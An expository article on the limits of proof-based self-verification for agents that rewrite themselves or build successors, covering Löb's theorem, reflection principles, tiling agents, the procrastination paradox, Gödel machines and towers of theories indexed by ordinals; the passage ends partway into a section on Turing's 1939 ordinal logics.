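# Limits on self-verification by agents that build successor systems

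## The question and the theorems behind it

An agent that rewrites its own program, or builds another program to carry on its work, needs some reason to expect the new program to reason correctly. Research on self-verification studies the case where that reason must be a mathematical proof. Its central results are limits derived from theorems that Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Martin Löb published between 1931 and 1955. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that earlier work on such agents required them to prove that their actions meet some criterion, and that Löb's theorem posed serious obstacles to this.

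Suppose a program A operates the gates of a dam. A reasons in a theory T, meaning a set of axioms that a computer can list, together with everything that follows from them. T might be Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers, or ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can formalize most of their subject. A moves a gate only after finding a proof in T that the move is safe. Its engineers offer a faster program B that uses the same theory and rule, and A has to decide whether to hand over the controls.

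From B's code, A can prove that B moves a gate only when T proves the move safe, but A needs to prove that every such move is actually safe. A cannot do this by checking B's proofs one at a time, because B will find most of them after the handover. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) says that the first agent has to affirm globally the correctness of any judgement its successor might make. A therefore has to prove that T is sound, meaning that everything T proves is true, or at least that T is sound for sentences about the safety of gates.

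One question is whether A can prove that a particular successor whose theory it knows, such as B, is sound. Another is whether A can state, and then prove, that every successor it might build is sound. A may be unable even to state the second claim, because it has to cover theories and languages that A has not yet described. (Philosophers call a concept indefinitely extensible when any definite account of its instances yields a further instance outside that account.) Gödel's and Löb's theorems settle most of what A can prove about B, and Tarski's theorem concerns what A can express.

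### Provability as arithmetic

PA is about numbers, but its language can also express statements about proofs. Gödel assigned a code number to every finite string of symbols, including every proof. A computer can check whether the number p codes a correct T-proof of the sentence with code n, and the language of arithmetic can express any relation that a computer can check. The formula "some number p codes a T-proof of the sentence with code n" is the provability predicate of T. The sentence written □φ applies this predicate to the code of φ.

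"T proves φ" is a statement about T made from outside T, whereas □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear as a line in a T-proof. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, draws this distinction before stating Löb's theorem, which makes little sense without it. A learns a sentence of the form □φ from B's code, but it wants φ itself.

The provability predicate of a theory such as PA meets three derivability conditions:

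- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains why conditions D1–D3 hold. A proof of φ has a code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ, which gives D1. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line. D3 amounts to carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA, which takes about a dozen pages of tedious detail. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first formulated such conditions in a 1939 textbook, and Löb later streamlined them.

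The diagonal lemma makes self-reference possible. For any formula F(x) that ascribes a property to the number x, there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to F(⌜S⌝), where ⌜S⌝ is the numeral for the code of S. To build S, let D(x) be the formula "F holds of the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for x into the formula with code x", and let d be the code of D. Then S is the sentence D(d). It ascribes F to the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for d into the formula with code d. That formula is D, so the resulting sentence is D(d) itself.

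Applying the lemma to the property of not being provable in T gives a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose T proved G. By D1 it would also prove □G, and by the equivalence it would prove ¬□G, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and since G is equivalent to its own unprovability, G is true.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem comes from formalizing this argument inside T. Write ⊥ for an absurdity such as 0 = 1, so that ¬□⊥ expresses that T is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction. Given D1 to D3, T proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If T also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and therefore G, which a consistent T cannot prove. So a consistent theory that meets the three conditions cannot prove its own consistency.

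### Löb's theorem

Consistency is weaker than soundness, and A might try to do without a general proof of either by proving □φ → φ only for the particular sentences φ that matter at the dam. Löb's theorem rules this out, because T proves □φ → φ only if T proves φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the theorem to a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability. Löb answered it three years later with this more general result.

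The proof starts from the assumption that T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then φ". T then proves each of these lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S → (□S → φ), from line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □S → □(□S → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 4 by D2.
6. □S → □□S, by D3.
7. □S → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
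8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
9. □S → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. S, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □S, from line 10 by D1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ, and the assumption is used only at line 8. The reasoning follows Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to establish that Santa Claus exists. Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the paradox, because the step from provability to truth is not automatic. T has to prove that step, and if it does so for φ, it also proves φ. Setting φ = ⊥ gives Gödel's second theorem again, since ¬□⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥ are the same claim.

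In the dam example, let φ be the sentence that a certain gate movement is safe. A would like to prove □φ → φ now and leave B to look for the proof of φ later. But the twelve lines turn any T-proof of □φ → φ into a T-proof of φ, so B has no proof left to find. In September 2026, Levine listed how much longer the new proof must be as an open question. If T does not prove φ, it does not prove □φ → φ either. The Löbian obstacle is that an agent that reasons in a theory cannot prove that a successor using the same theory will reach only true conclusions.

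The problem arises only for proofs that A has not seen. If B sends A a finished proof of φ, A can check it line by line and assert φ without assuming that T is sound. Weaver therefore mentions one way to avoid the problem, which is to forbid the successor to act and use it only as a theorem-proving assistant. The problem is much harder if the successor is allowed to act.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that Löb's theorem holds for any operator that meets the same conditions as provability, so replacing proof with a looser notion of knowledge or belief does not help an agent whose beliefs meet those conditions. There is also no overlooked law of provability that would remove the obstacle. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that the modal logic GL captures every general principle about provability that can be written with □ and the propositional connectives and proved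 in theories such as PA. GL's characteristic axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, is Löb's theorem in the form that T itself proves.

Peter Smith's lecture notes at Logic Matters describe a provability predicate that avoids Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It counts a derivation as a proof only if no derivation with a smaller code reaches the opposite conclusion. When T is consistent, every derivation passes this test, so the predicate picks out exactly the theorems of T. Even a weak arithmetic proves that no two proofs of this kind contradict each other. But it proves this about every theory, including inconsistent ones, so the result is no evidence that T is consistent. The predicate also violates D2, because φ and φ → ψ may both have proofs of this kind while ψ has none.

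### Truth, and truth up to a fixed complexity

A wants the general statement that, for every sentence φ, if T proves φ, then φ is true. Tarski's undefinability theorem (1933) shows that the language of arithmetic has no formula for "is true". If it had such a formula, W(x), then W(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ would hold for every sentence φ of arithmetic. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬W(x), gives a sentence L that is equivalent to ¬W(⌜L⌝). But L would also be equivalent to W(⌜L⌝), which is a contradiction, so no such W exists.

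*The Unprovability of Consistency* shows that the same conclusion follows from Löb's theorem. If T proved every equivalence W(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ, then W would satisfy D1 to D3, and T would prove W(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every sentence.

T can express its own consistency but cannot prove it. If T is a theory of arithmetic, it cannot even express its own soundness, because its language has no sentence that means "everything T proves is true". A richer language, such as that of set theory, can define truth for arithmetic but not for itself. Defining truth for each language in a still richer one leads to a hierarchy of languages.

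Tarski's theorem rules out a definition of truth for all arithmetical sentences at once, but truth can be defined for all sentences up to any fixed complexity. Logicians measure complexity by counting alternations of "for every number" and "there is a number". In the simplest sentences, called bounded sentences, every such phrase has a limit, as in "for every x below 100", so a finite calculation can decide whether they are true. A Π1 sentence puts an unlimited "for every" in front of a bounded formula, and a Σ1 sentence puts an unlimited "there is" in front of one. A Πn+1 sentence puts "for every" in front of a Σn formula, and a Σn+1 sentence puts "there is" in front of a Πn formula.

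In the dam example, "At every time step t, the simulated water level is below the crest" is a Π1 sentence, because each step can be checked mechanically and a single failure refutes the whole sentence. "For every time t at which the alarm sounds, there is a later time at which the gate closes" is Π2. No finite run of the simulation can refute it, because the gate may still close later. The consistency of T is also a Π1 sentence, since it amounts to "no number codes a T-proof of ⊥".

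Partial truth predicates follow the same hierarchy of complexity. The construction in *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) begins with a truth definition for bounded formulas, whose truth can be calculated. A Σ1 sentence is then true if some number, substituted for its first variable, makes the remaining bounded sentence true. A Π2 sentence is true if every number, substituted for its first variable, gives a true Σ1 sentence. Higher levels continue in the same way, each adding one quantifier to the definition. A single definition covering all levels would need infinitely many quantifiers, but a formula can have only finitely many.

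The liar argument does not produce a contradiction for these predicates. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) notes that the standard truth predicate for Πn formulas is itself a Πn formula. A liar sentence for it would have to be equivalent to the negation of a Πn formula, which is Σn, so it would fall outside the class of sentences that the predicate covers.

### The ladder of reflection principles

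With partial truth predicates in hand, A can express a good deal of what it wants to know about T, in graded doses. A reflection principle is a statement or schema to the effect that what a given theory proves is true. The main ones, from weakest to strongest, are these:

| Principle | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | T proves no contradiction | one Π1 sentence |
| n-consistency | T is consistent with every true Πn sentence | one Πn+1 sentence for each n |
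| Uniform reflection | for each formula φ(x): for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x) | an infinite list of sentences |
| Global reflection | every theorem of T is true | one sentence, in a language with an added truth predicate |

Every Π1 theorem of a consistent theory is true, provided the theory contains a little arithmetic. If such a theory T proved a false Π1 sentence, some number would fail the mechanical check. T can carry out the check for that number, so it would also prove the negation and be inconsistent. Logic Matters gives this argument and a version inside T, which shows that adding the consistency of T as an axiom has exactly the same effect as adding □φ → φ for every Π1 sentence φ. If A cares only that the water never passes the crest, a proof that T is consistent would therefore be enough, but Gödel's theorem prevents A from proving even that.

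A shorter argument gives the same negative result. If T proved □G → G for the Π1 sentence G, it would prove G, because it also proves ¬□G → G. A consistent T cannot prove G. This argument needs only the first incompleteness theorem and does not require proving D3. In a 1967 note, repeated in 1972, Gödel called a result of this kind the best and most general version of the unprovability of consistency.

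A consistent theory can prove that the gate closes after every alarm even if it doesn't. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". If a gate is built to close when a search for a contradiction in PA succeeds, the enlarged theory proves that the gate will close, but it never does. The enlarged theory is consistent but not 1-consistent. In *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) use a partial truth predicate to write the n-consistency of a theory T as a single sentence: for every Πn sentence φ, if φ is true, then T together with φ is consistent. They also note that a theory is n-consistent exactly when all its Σn theorems are true, and exactly when all its Πn+1 theorems are true. A proof of 1-consistency would therefore cover the claim that the gate closes after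 every alarm, which is a Π2 sentence. Sentences with more quantifier alternations need a larger n.

Uniform reflection covers all levels, but only as a schema, with a separate sentence for each formula φ(x). No single sentence of arithmetic expresses them all. (Local reflection, the list of all sentences □φ → φ, is weaker because it does not generalize over the numbers x.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) notes that, for truth principles, a general sentence implies all the instances of the corresponding schema, but the instances together need not imply the general sentence. An agent with only the schema could approve its successor's conclusions formula by formula and still be unable to prove that all of them are true.

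Global reflection is the single sentence saying that everything a theory proves is true. According to *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017), Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy took it to be the intended statement of a theory's soundness. It requires a new symbol for truth and axioms for that symbol, without which the sentence would be empty. With suitable axioms, it implies every instance of uniform reflection and more. *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020) reports Henryk Kotlarski's result that, for PA, global reflection has the same arithmetical consequences as adding uniform reflection to PA, then adding uniform reflection for the enlarged theory, and so on through every finite stage.

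Each of these principles implies that T is consistent, so no consistent T of the usual kind proves any of them about itself. A theory can, however, prove such principles about a different theory. For example, PA with certain truth axioms added proves that every theorem of PA is true, but this proof does not establish that the extended theory is itself sound.

### Believing a theory without proving it sound

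A can rely on T without contradiction while failing to prove that T is reliable, because failing to prove a statement is different from proving its negation. If PA is sound, for example, it proves neither its own consistency nor its own inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that derivability is always relative to some formal system, and that the second theorem is about what a system can derive within itself. The theorem gives no reason to doubt that the system is consistent.

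Even if T proved its own consistency, the proof would tell someone who doubted T nothing, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Confidence in PA has to come from elsewhere, for instance from understanding its axioms and seeing that they are correct about the numbers. Gödel remarked in a 1951 lecture that a person who perceives some axioms to be correct also perceives them to be consistent, and so "has a mathematical insight not derivable from his axioms". On Gödel's account, such a person contradicts himself only if he also claims that the axioms contain all of mathematics.

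Some philosophers go further and hold that believing a theory involves believing that it is sound. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) examines the view that anyone who accepts a theory is committed at least to every instance of its uniform reflection. Smith's notes suggest that a person who works in T might accept its theorems as they come, notice this readiness to accept them, and then endorse the reflection principle as well. That step is reasonable, but it takes the person from T to a stronger theory.

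A human mathematician can simply take this step, but program A cannot, because its rule accepts only proofs in T. Its designers could add the soundness of T to its axioms, and A could then approve B, which still reasons in T. But A would then be reasoning in a stronger theory, and it could not approve a successor that also reasoned in that stronger theory.

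## An agent that acts only on a proof of safety

In a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the problem of approving a successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing the draft, describes agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this tiling because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They refined the work at two workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, in November 2012 and April 2013.

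Their agents have a goal G and may take an action only after proving that it either achieves G or changes nothing that matters. Leaving out the harmless case, a parent A can learn the following from the code of its offspring B:

For every action x: if B does x, then □(if B does x, then G).

To approve B, A needs the same sentence without the box:

For every action x: if B does x, then G.

If A and B reason in the same theory, Löb's theorem prevents A from removing the box in general.

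### Approving a successor without predicting it

A would not need to remove the box if it could work out each of B's future actions and prove each one safe. But A would then have done B's thinking itself, and B would be of little use. The online encyclopedia Arbital's article *Vingean reflection*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, defines the term as reasoning about a cognitive system whose exact outputs one cannot predict, especially a system very similar to oneself. Its example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. The programmers did not know which moves Deep Blue would make or how Kasparov would reply. But they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, which justified a more abstract belief that it would play effectively to win.

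An agent faces the same situation when it only continues thinking. A chess program deciding whether to think for another minute cannot predict what it will conclude, but it has to expect the extra minute to help it win rather than lose. According to Arbital, the theory of tiling agents expresses this limit on prediction as a rule that A may mention B's actions in a formula only inside a quantifier, as in "for every action x" above.

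MIRI's *New report* presents Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's 2015 survey of this work. They argue that expected utility maximization, the usual model of rational choice, does not account for the limit on prediction. Such an agent rates an action by its consequences, and the consequences of building B depend on what B goes on to do. They turn to formal proof because a single proof can cover all of B's possible actions without listing them.

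### The suggester and the verifier

Fallenstein and Soares worked through the problem for one simple agent in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). They started from a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring to treat an agent as part of its environment, where outside forces can observe or alter its workings. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, assumes that its future versions will choose the best actions, but an agent that treats its future versions as part of the world has to establish that they will behave well.

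The agent makes one observation o and chooses one action a, each from a finite set. An action includes the agent's resulting internal state, so rewriting its own program is an action, as are leaving the program unchanged and moving a robot's arm. EU(o, a) is the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action a after observation o. The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory and never has to calculate its value.

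A fallback policy supplies a default action f(o) for every observation. A separate program, the suggester, tries to find something better, and nobody has to trust it fully. It must return an action a together with a formal proof, in a theory T such as ZFC, of the target theorem

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If the suggester reports failure or the proof contains an error, the agent takes the default action f(o).

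At the dam, the fallback might be to leave every gate where it is. Fallenstein and Soares note that it may not be possible to write a fallback policy that solves the world's most pressing problems, but that "do nothing" is at least unlikely to destroy the world. The suggester is meant to find a more useful action.

A designer can argue from outside T that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. The agent either takes the default action, in which case it does equally well, or takes an action that T proves is at least as good. To conclude that such an action really is at least as good, the designer relies on T being sound, meaning that its theorems are true. When the agent considers a successor of the same design, it has to make this argument itself, inside T.

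### The argument for approving a rewrite

Suppose that action a replaces agent A with agent B, another suggester-verifier agent, which has its own fallback policy f′ and accepts proofs in a theory T′. After the next observation o′, which has probability p(o′), B takes the action B(o′), and EU′ gives the expected utilities at that point. With probability p₀, the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so B never observes and acts in the normal way. The expected utility in that case is u₀.

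Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves two statements about the environment:

(1) EU(o, a) = p₀·u₀ + Σ p(o′)·EU′(o′, B(o′))

(2) p₀·u₀ + Σ p(o′)·EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

The sums run over all possible next observations. Statement (1) means that action a puts B in charge, so the value of a depends on what B does next. Statement (2) means that even if B took only its default actions, the rewrite would be at least as good as A's default action now.

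A could then prove the target theorem if it could also prove that B never does worse than its own fallback policy:

(3) For every o′: EU′(o′, B(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))

Suppose, for example, that a breakdown has probability 0.1 and utility 0.2. The next observation is "no alarm" with probability 0.6 and "alarm" with probability 0.3, and B's default actions are worth 0.9 and 0.5 in these two cases. The left side of (2) is then 0.02 + 0.54 + 0.15 = 0.71. If A's own default action is worth 0.70, statement (2) holds. By (3), B's actual choices are worth at least 0.9 and 0.5, so the rewrite is worth at least 0.71, and A can approve it without knowing which gates B will move.

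Statement (3) is not an assumption, because A has to derive it from B's design. The derivation needs a further assumption, which concerns the two theories and not the environment. Write □′ for provability in T′. For every formula φ(n), T must prove

(4) For every number n: □′φ(n) → φ(n)

This is uniform reflection for T′. Observations and actions are finite in number, so numbers can stand for them, and A can apply (4) to the formula "EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))". The derivation of (3) then takes three steps:

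- By inspecting B's code, T proves that for every o′, either B takes its default action or T′ proves that B's action is at least as good as the default.
- If B takes its default action, the two sides of (3) are equal.
- If T′ proves that B's action is at least as good, then by (4) it is at least as good.

This gives (3), which with (1) and (2) proves the target theorem. The suggester can now offer the rewrite with a valid proof, and A will carry it out. The argument stays within the limit on prediction because it refers to B's actions only in statements quantified by "for every o′".

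### When both agents use the same theory

The natural choice is T = T′, so that the agent keeps its theory when it rewrites itself. The diagonal lemma lets us construct a theory that extends ZFC and has (4) for itself among its axioms. But uniform reflection implies consistency, so this theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. An inconsistent theory proves every target theorem, including those that favour disastrous actions, so the verifier would be worthless.

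Löb's theorem also rules out keeping (4) only for the single formula that the argument uses. If T proves (4) for one formula φ(n) about its own proofs, then T already proves that φ(n) holds for every n. Here, T would prove that, after every observation, every possible action is at least as good as the default. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the new fallback policy would then be the worst of all possible policies. If a designer chose "do nothing" as the default because it is fairly safe, the agent would prove that no action is worse than doing nothing.

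### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the failure is not just an artefact of using formal proofs, even though Gödel's and Löb's theorems depend on details of formal proof. They use an example that Yudkowsky introduced in 2013 as the procrastination paradox. An agent's only goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. At each time step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

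The agent reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed eventually even if it waits again. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases and that it can safely wait, so it waits. At the next step it is in the same situation and reasons in the same way, so it never presses the button.

The formal version uses the suggester-verifier agent with "press" as its fallback action. Pressing has utility 1, and waiting has the utility of whatever the agent chooses at the next step. To approve waiting, the agent needs a T-proof that waiting is worth at least 1. T proves this by considering two cases. If the agent presses at the next step, the result is worth 1. If it waits again, its verifier must have accepted a T-proof that waiting is worth at least 1, and by (4) with T = T′ that theorem is true.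 The next choice is worth at least 1 in both cases, so waiting now is too. The agent therefore waits, and it can reuse the proof at every later step.

The formal failure is unsurprising, because an inconsistent theory proves every target theorem. The informal reasoning is more troubling, because it contains no visible contradiction and uses nothing specific to formal logic. It requires only that the agent trust its successor enough. At each step, the agent can justify waiting on the grounds that the work will be done at a later step, so the work may never get done.

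The paradox depends on there being no last step. If the button stopped working after step 100, the agent at step 100 would have no successor to rely on and would press it. The problem still matters even though no machine runs forever, because tiling aims to let agents keep approving successors without a limit set in advance, and an agent that reasons without such a limit has no last step to work backwards from.

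If ZFC replaces both T and T′, assumption (4) fails, and so does the argument for approving a rewrite. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it prevents A, at the dam, from justifying even a harmless change to its program. But it helps the agent with the button, which has no proof in favour of waiting and therefore takes its fallback action of pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle can be seen as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox.

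If ZFC is sound, the suggester cannot return a valid proof in favour of waiting. The suggester is deterministic and every step is identical, so if it returned such a proof once, it would return it at every step. The agent would then never press the button, and the theorem that waiting is worth at least 1 would be false.

A remedy for the Löbian obstacle must therefore not bring the paradox back. This is hard because waiting leaves the agent's program unchanged and so looks like the safest rewrite. If a remedy lets an agent approve any identical copy of itself on the ground that the copy reasons as well as the original, the agent can also put off pressing the button forever.

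### The Gödel machine

A decade before this analysis, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a general problem solver that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, such as a reinforcement learner, and a proof searcher running alongside it. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards, what its designers know about the environment, and the utility function the machine is to maximize. The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it gives higher utility than continuing with the present code. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may overwrite all of the old software, including the proof searcher.

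Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is globally optimal in the sense that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another replacement later. Continuing with the present code would include all the replacements the searcher might still find, so a proof that switching is better already accounts for them. According to Schmidhuber, the same proof also covers every later self-modification that the switch leads to. The machine then needs no higher level of software to check how it modifies itself.

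The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistency is not enough in general. A consistent theory can prove that a gate will close when it never does, and it could likewise prove that a harmful switch is useful. The conclusion requires axioms that are sound for target theorems. A designer who trusts the axioms can assume this, but the machine cannot derive it from them.

Fallenstein and Soares describe the Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is to remain one, and they treat doing nothing as a rewrite into an identical agent. If the machine considers switching to another Gödel machine with the same axioms, its verifier cannot prove that the new machine's theory is consistent. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares regard this as undesirable.

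One of Schmidhuber's examples shows the disagreement most clearly. He suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, since making the change would take a negligible part of the machine's lifetime. But finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is good. If the axioms led to harmful rewrites, a faster searcher would make those rewrites sooner. To prove that the speed-up is useful, the machine would in general have to prove that its later rewrites will be good, and Löb's theorem blocks that step.

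Fallenstein and Soares find a further difficulty in comparing a proposed action with continuing as before. The machine cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If it is, the machine might later accept a proof in favour of an arbitrary policy, which might happen to be the best one possible. So the machine cannot prove that the proposed action is strictly better than continuing. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem, which requires only that switching be at least as good as continuing, but the difficulty remains because the proposed action may still be worse than the best policy.

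The difficulty does not affect every case. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine could get the highest possible reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its current program is running a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Each step of delay loses reward that no later policy can recover. The machine can therefore prove that pressing now is strictly better, even if continuing the set-up would end in the best possible policy, and it can approve the switch without trusting any future proof.

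Schmidhuber acknowledges a limit of this kind. Even with unlimited computing power, he writes, a Gödel machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". This does not trouble him because if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, humans cannot do much about it either. That reply fits mathematical problems on which humans and machines are equally stuck, but it fits less well when a designer who trusts ZFC would approve a small change at once and the machine, confined to proofs in ZFC, cannot. The optimality theorem holds in both cases because it describes only the switches the machine makes and does not guarantee that it will make any.

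No automatic test can judge every proposed update correctly, whether or not the test uses proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) model the test as a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. They construct an update that runs the test on its own code, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. The test must therefore either accept an update that isn't an improvement or reject an update that is. This result depends on an update built to defeat the test, whereas the Löbian obstacle also arises for ordinary successors, including an exact copy of the agent.

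### Whether formal proof is the right model

Real agents, such as robots and trading programs, have to act on uncertain evidence and do not decide what to do by proving theorems about the world. Schmidhuber replies that one can add the axioms of probability theory and let the machine prove theorems about expected rewards. This allows for uncertainty about the environment but does not help with the Löbian obstacle, because the machine still acts only on proofs and still has to reason about what its successor's proofs establish.

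In the 2015 survey, Fallenstein and Soares agree that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They defend the model because formal logic, though a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, is well suited to reasoning about source code, and because they expect a self-improving system to use it whenever it needs very high confidence in some property of its next version. The need for high confidence grows with the number of rewrites. If each of a million rewrites has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent.

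Their other reply is that similar problems appear without formal proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the procrastination paradox arises for that system in almost the same form. This is the stronger of the two replies because it rests on a worked example rather than a forecast of how future systems will be built. But the example establishes the problem for only one other idealized reasoner.

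The forum post *escaping the loebian obstacle* raises a different objection. Any agent that relies on a logic must already believe, from outside that logic, that its conclusions are true. The post argues that the obstacle disappears if the agent extends this belief to proofs that other agents find. Such a belief is coherent, but it is useful only if it affects the agent's decisions. A verifier that accepts only T-proofs will ignore it. If the designers add it to the axioms, the agent reasons in a stronger theory than T. If the agent may act on it directly, the agent with the button can use it to justify waiting, since the informal version of the paradox requires only trust in the successor's reasoning.

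An agent may also be able to do without full self-approval. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a later post about tiling research, would rather assume that some part of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the rest becomes very capable. The agent would then never have to approve a replacement for the fixed part. Schmidhuber's design has no fixed part, and he counts this among its main advantages. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the Löbian obstacle among the formal barriers to self-improvement, but its construction requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, rather than exact self-verification.

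## Towers of theories in which each successor is weaker

Löb's theorem blocks the argument for approving a rewrite when parent and successor use the same theory, but the parent's theory may be the stronger one. Fallenstein and Soares describe the simplest arrangement of this kind, which comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with every sentence of the form

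For every number k: □ₙφ(k) → φ(k)

where □ₙ stands for provability in Tₙ and φ is any formula of set theory. Each theory in this tower has uniform reflection for the theory below it among its axioms.

Suppose A, at the dam, reasons in T₇. It can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent in charge reasons in plain ZFC, and the argument justifies no further rewrite.

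The procrastination paradox does not return if each decision to wait also moves the agent with the button down one level. An agent that starts in T₇ can then wait at most seven times, because at T₀ it reasons in plain ZFC and presses the button.

A designer could start the agent in T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ instead, but would still have to set the number of rewrites in advance. Correcting a misprint in the code uses up a level, just as a complete redesign does. Each successor also proves less than its parent. For example, T₇ proves the consistency of T₆, which T₆ itself does not prove. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution particularly satisfactory, but they think it may lead to better ones.

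The tower also needs an outside assumption, since ZFC cannot prove even its own consistency. Fallenstein and Soares assume ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations of set theory. If such a cardinal exists, the sets built in fewer than that many stages form a structure in which all the axioms of ZFC hold. The whole numbers in this structure are the ordinary ones, so anything that counts as a proof inside it is a real proof. Every theorem of ZFC is therefore true in it, so the axioms of T₁ hold there too. The same argument can be repeated for T₂, T₃ and every later level, so all of them are consistent. The designer has to assume that the cardinal exists, because any level of the tower that proved it would also prove its own consistency, which no consistent level can do.

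### Counting down from infinity

Ordinals are numbers that mark positions in an ordered sequence, including positions after infinitely many others. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite ones. It is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on up to ω·2, and much later by ω², ω^ω and ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Any nonempty collection of ordinals has a least member, so no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

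The tower extends to infinite ordinals. T_ω contains everything in the finite levels, T_{ω+1} adds the soundness of T_ω, and so on. An agent in T_ω can approve a successor in Tₙ for any finite n, so it can wait to see how many rewrites it needs before choosing n. From ω·2 it can choose a number of rewrites, use them up and then choose again. From ω² it can first choose how many such choices it will have. But every chain of approvals ends after finitely many steps, because each approval moves to a lower ordinal and a decreasing sequence of ordinals cannot be infinite.

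T_ω+1 is difficult to define formally. To write "everything T_ω proves is true" as a formal axiom, the designer needs a program that lists the axioms of T_ω. Many programs list the same axioms, and the informal definition does not determine which one to use (Walsh 2021, *On the hierarchy of natural theories*). The choice matters because a theory may be unable to prove that two such programs have the same output.

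An ordinal notation is a program that stands for an ordinal. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, gives a simple system of notations, adapted from one that Stephen Kleene published in 1938. The notations are the smallest collection of programs such that a program belongs to it whenever everything the program prints belongs to it. Each notation stands for the least ordinal greater than the ordinals of all its outputs:

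- The program "End" prints nothing, so it stands for 0.
- A program that prints only "End" stands for 1, and a program that prints only that program stands for 2.
- A loop that prints all these programs, one after another without stopping, stands for ω.

Every program p determines a theory T_p, which consists of the base theory plus axioms stating that T_q is sound for each program q that p prints. For example, if p is a notation for 3, T_p is the third level of the tower. The definition also assigns theories to programs that are not notations, and these theories may be inconsistent.

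### Turing's theorem

An agent moves down the tower, but a designer choosing its starting level wants to know what the higher levels prove. Adding an axiom that a theory is sound gives a stronger theory, which proves some truths the original doesn't. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1939) found that repeating this step through the infinite ordinals eventually proves every true Π1 sentence. In the modern version, which starts from PA, each true Π1 sentence is provable at level ω+1 for some choice of ordinal notation.

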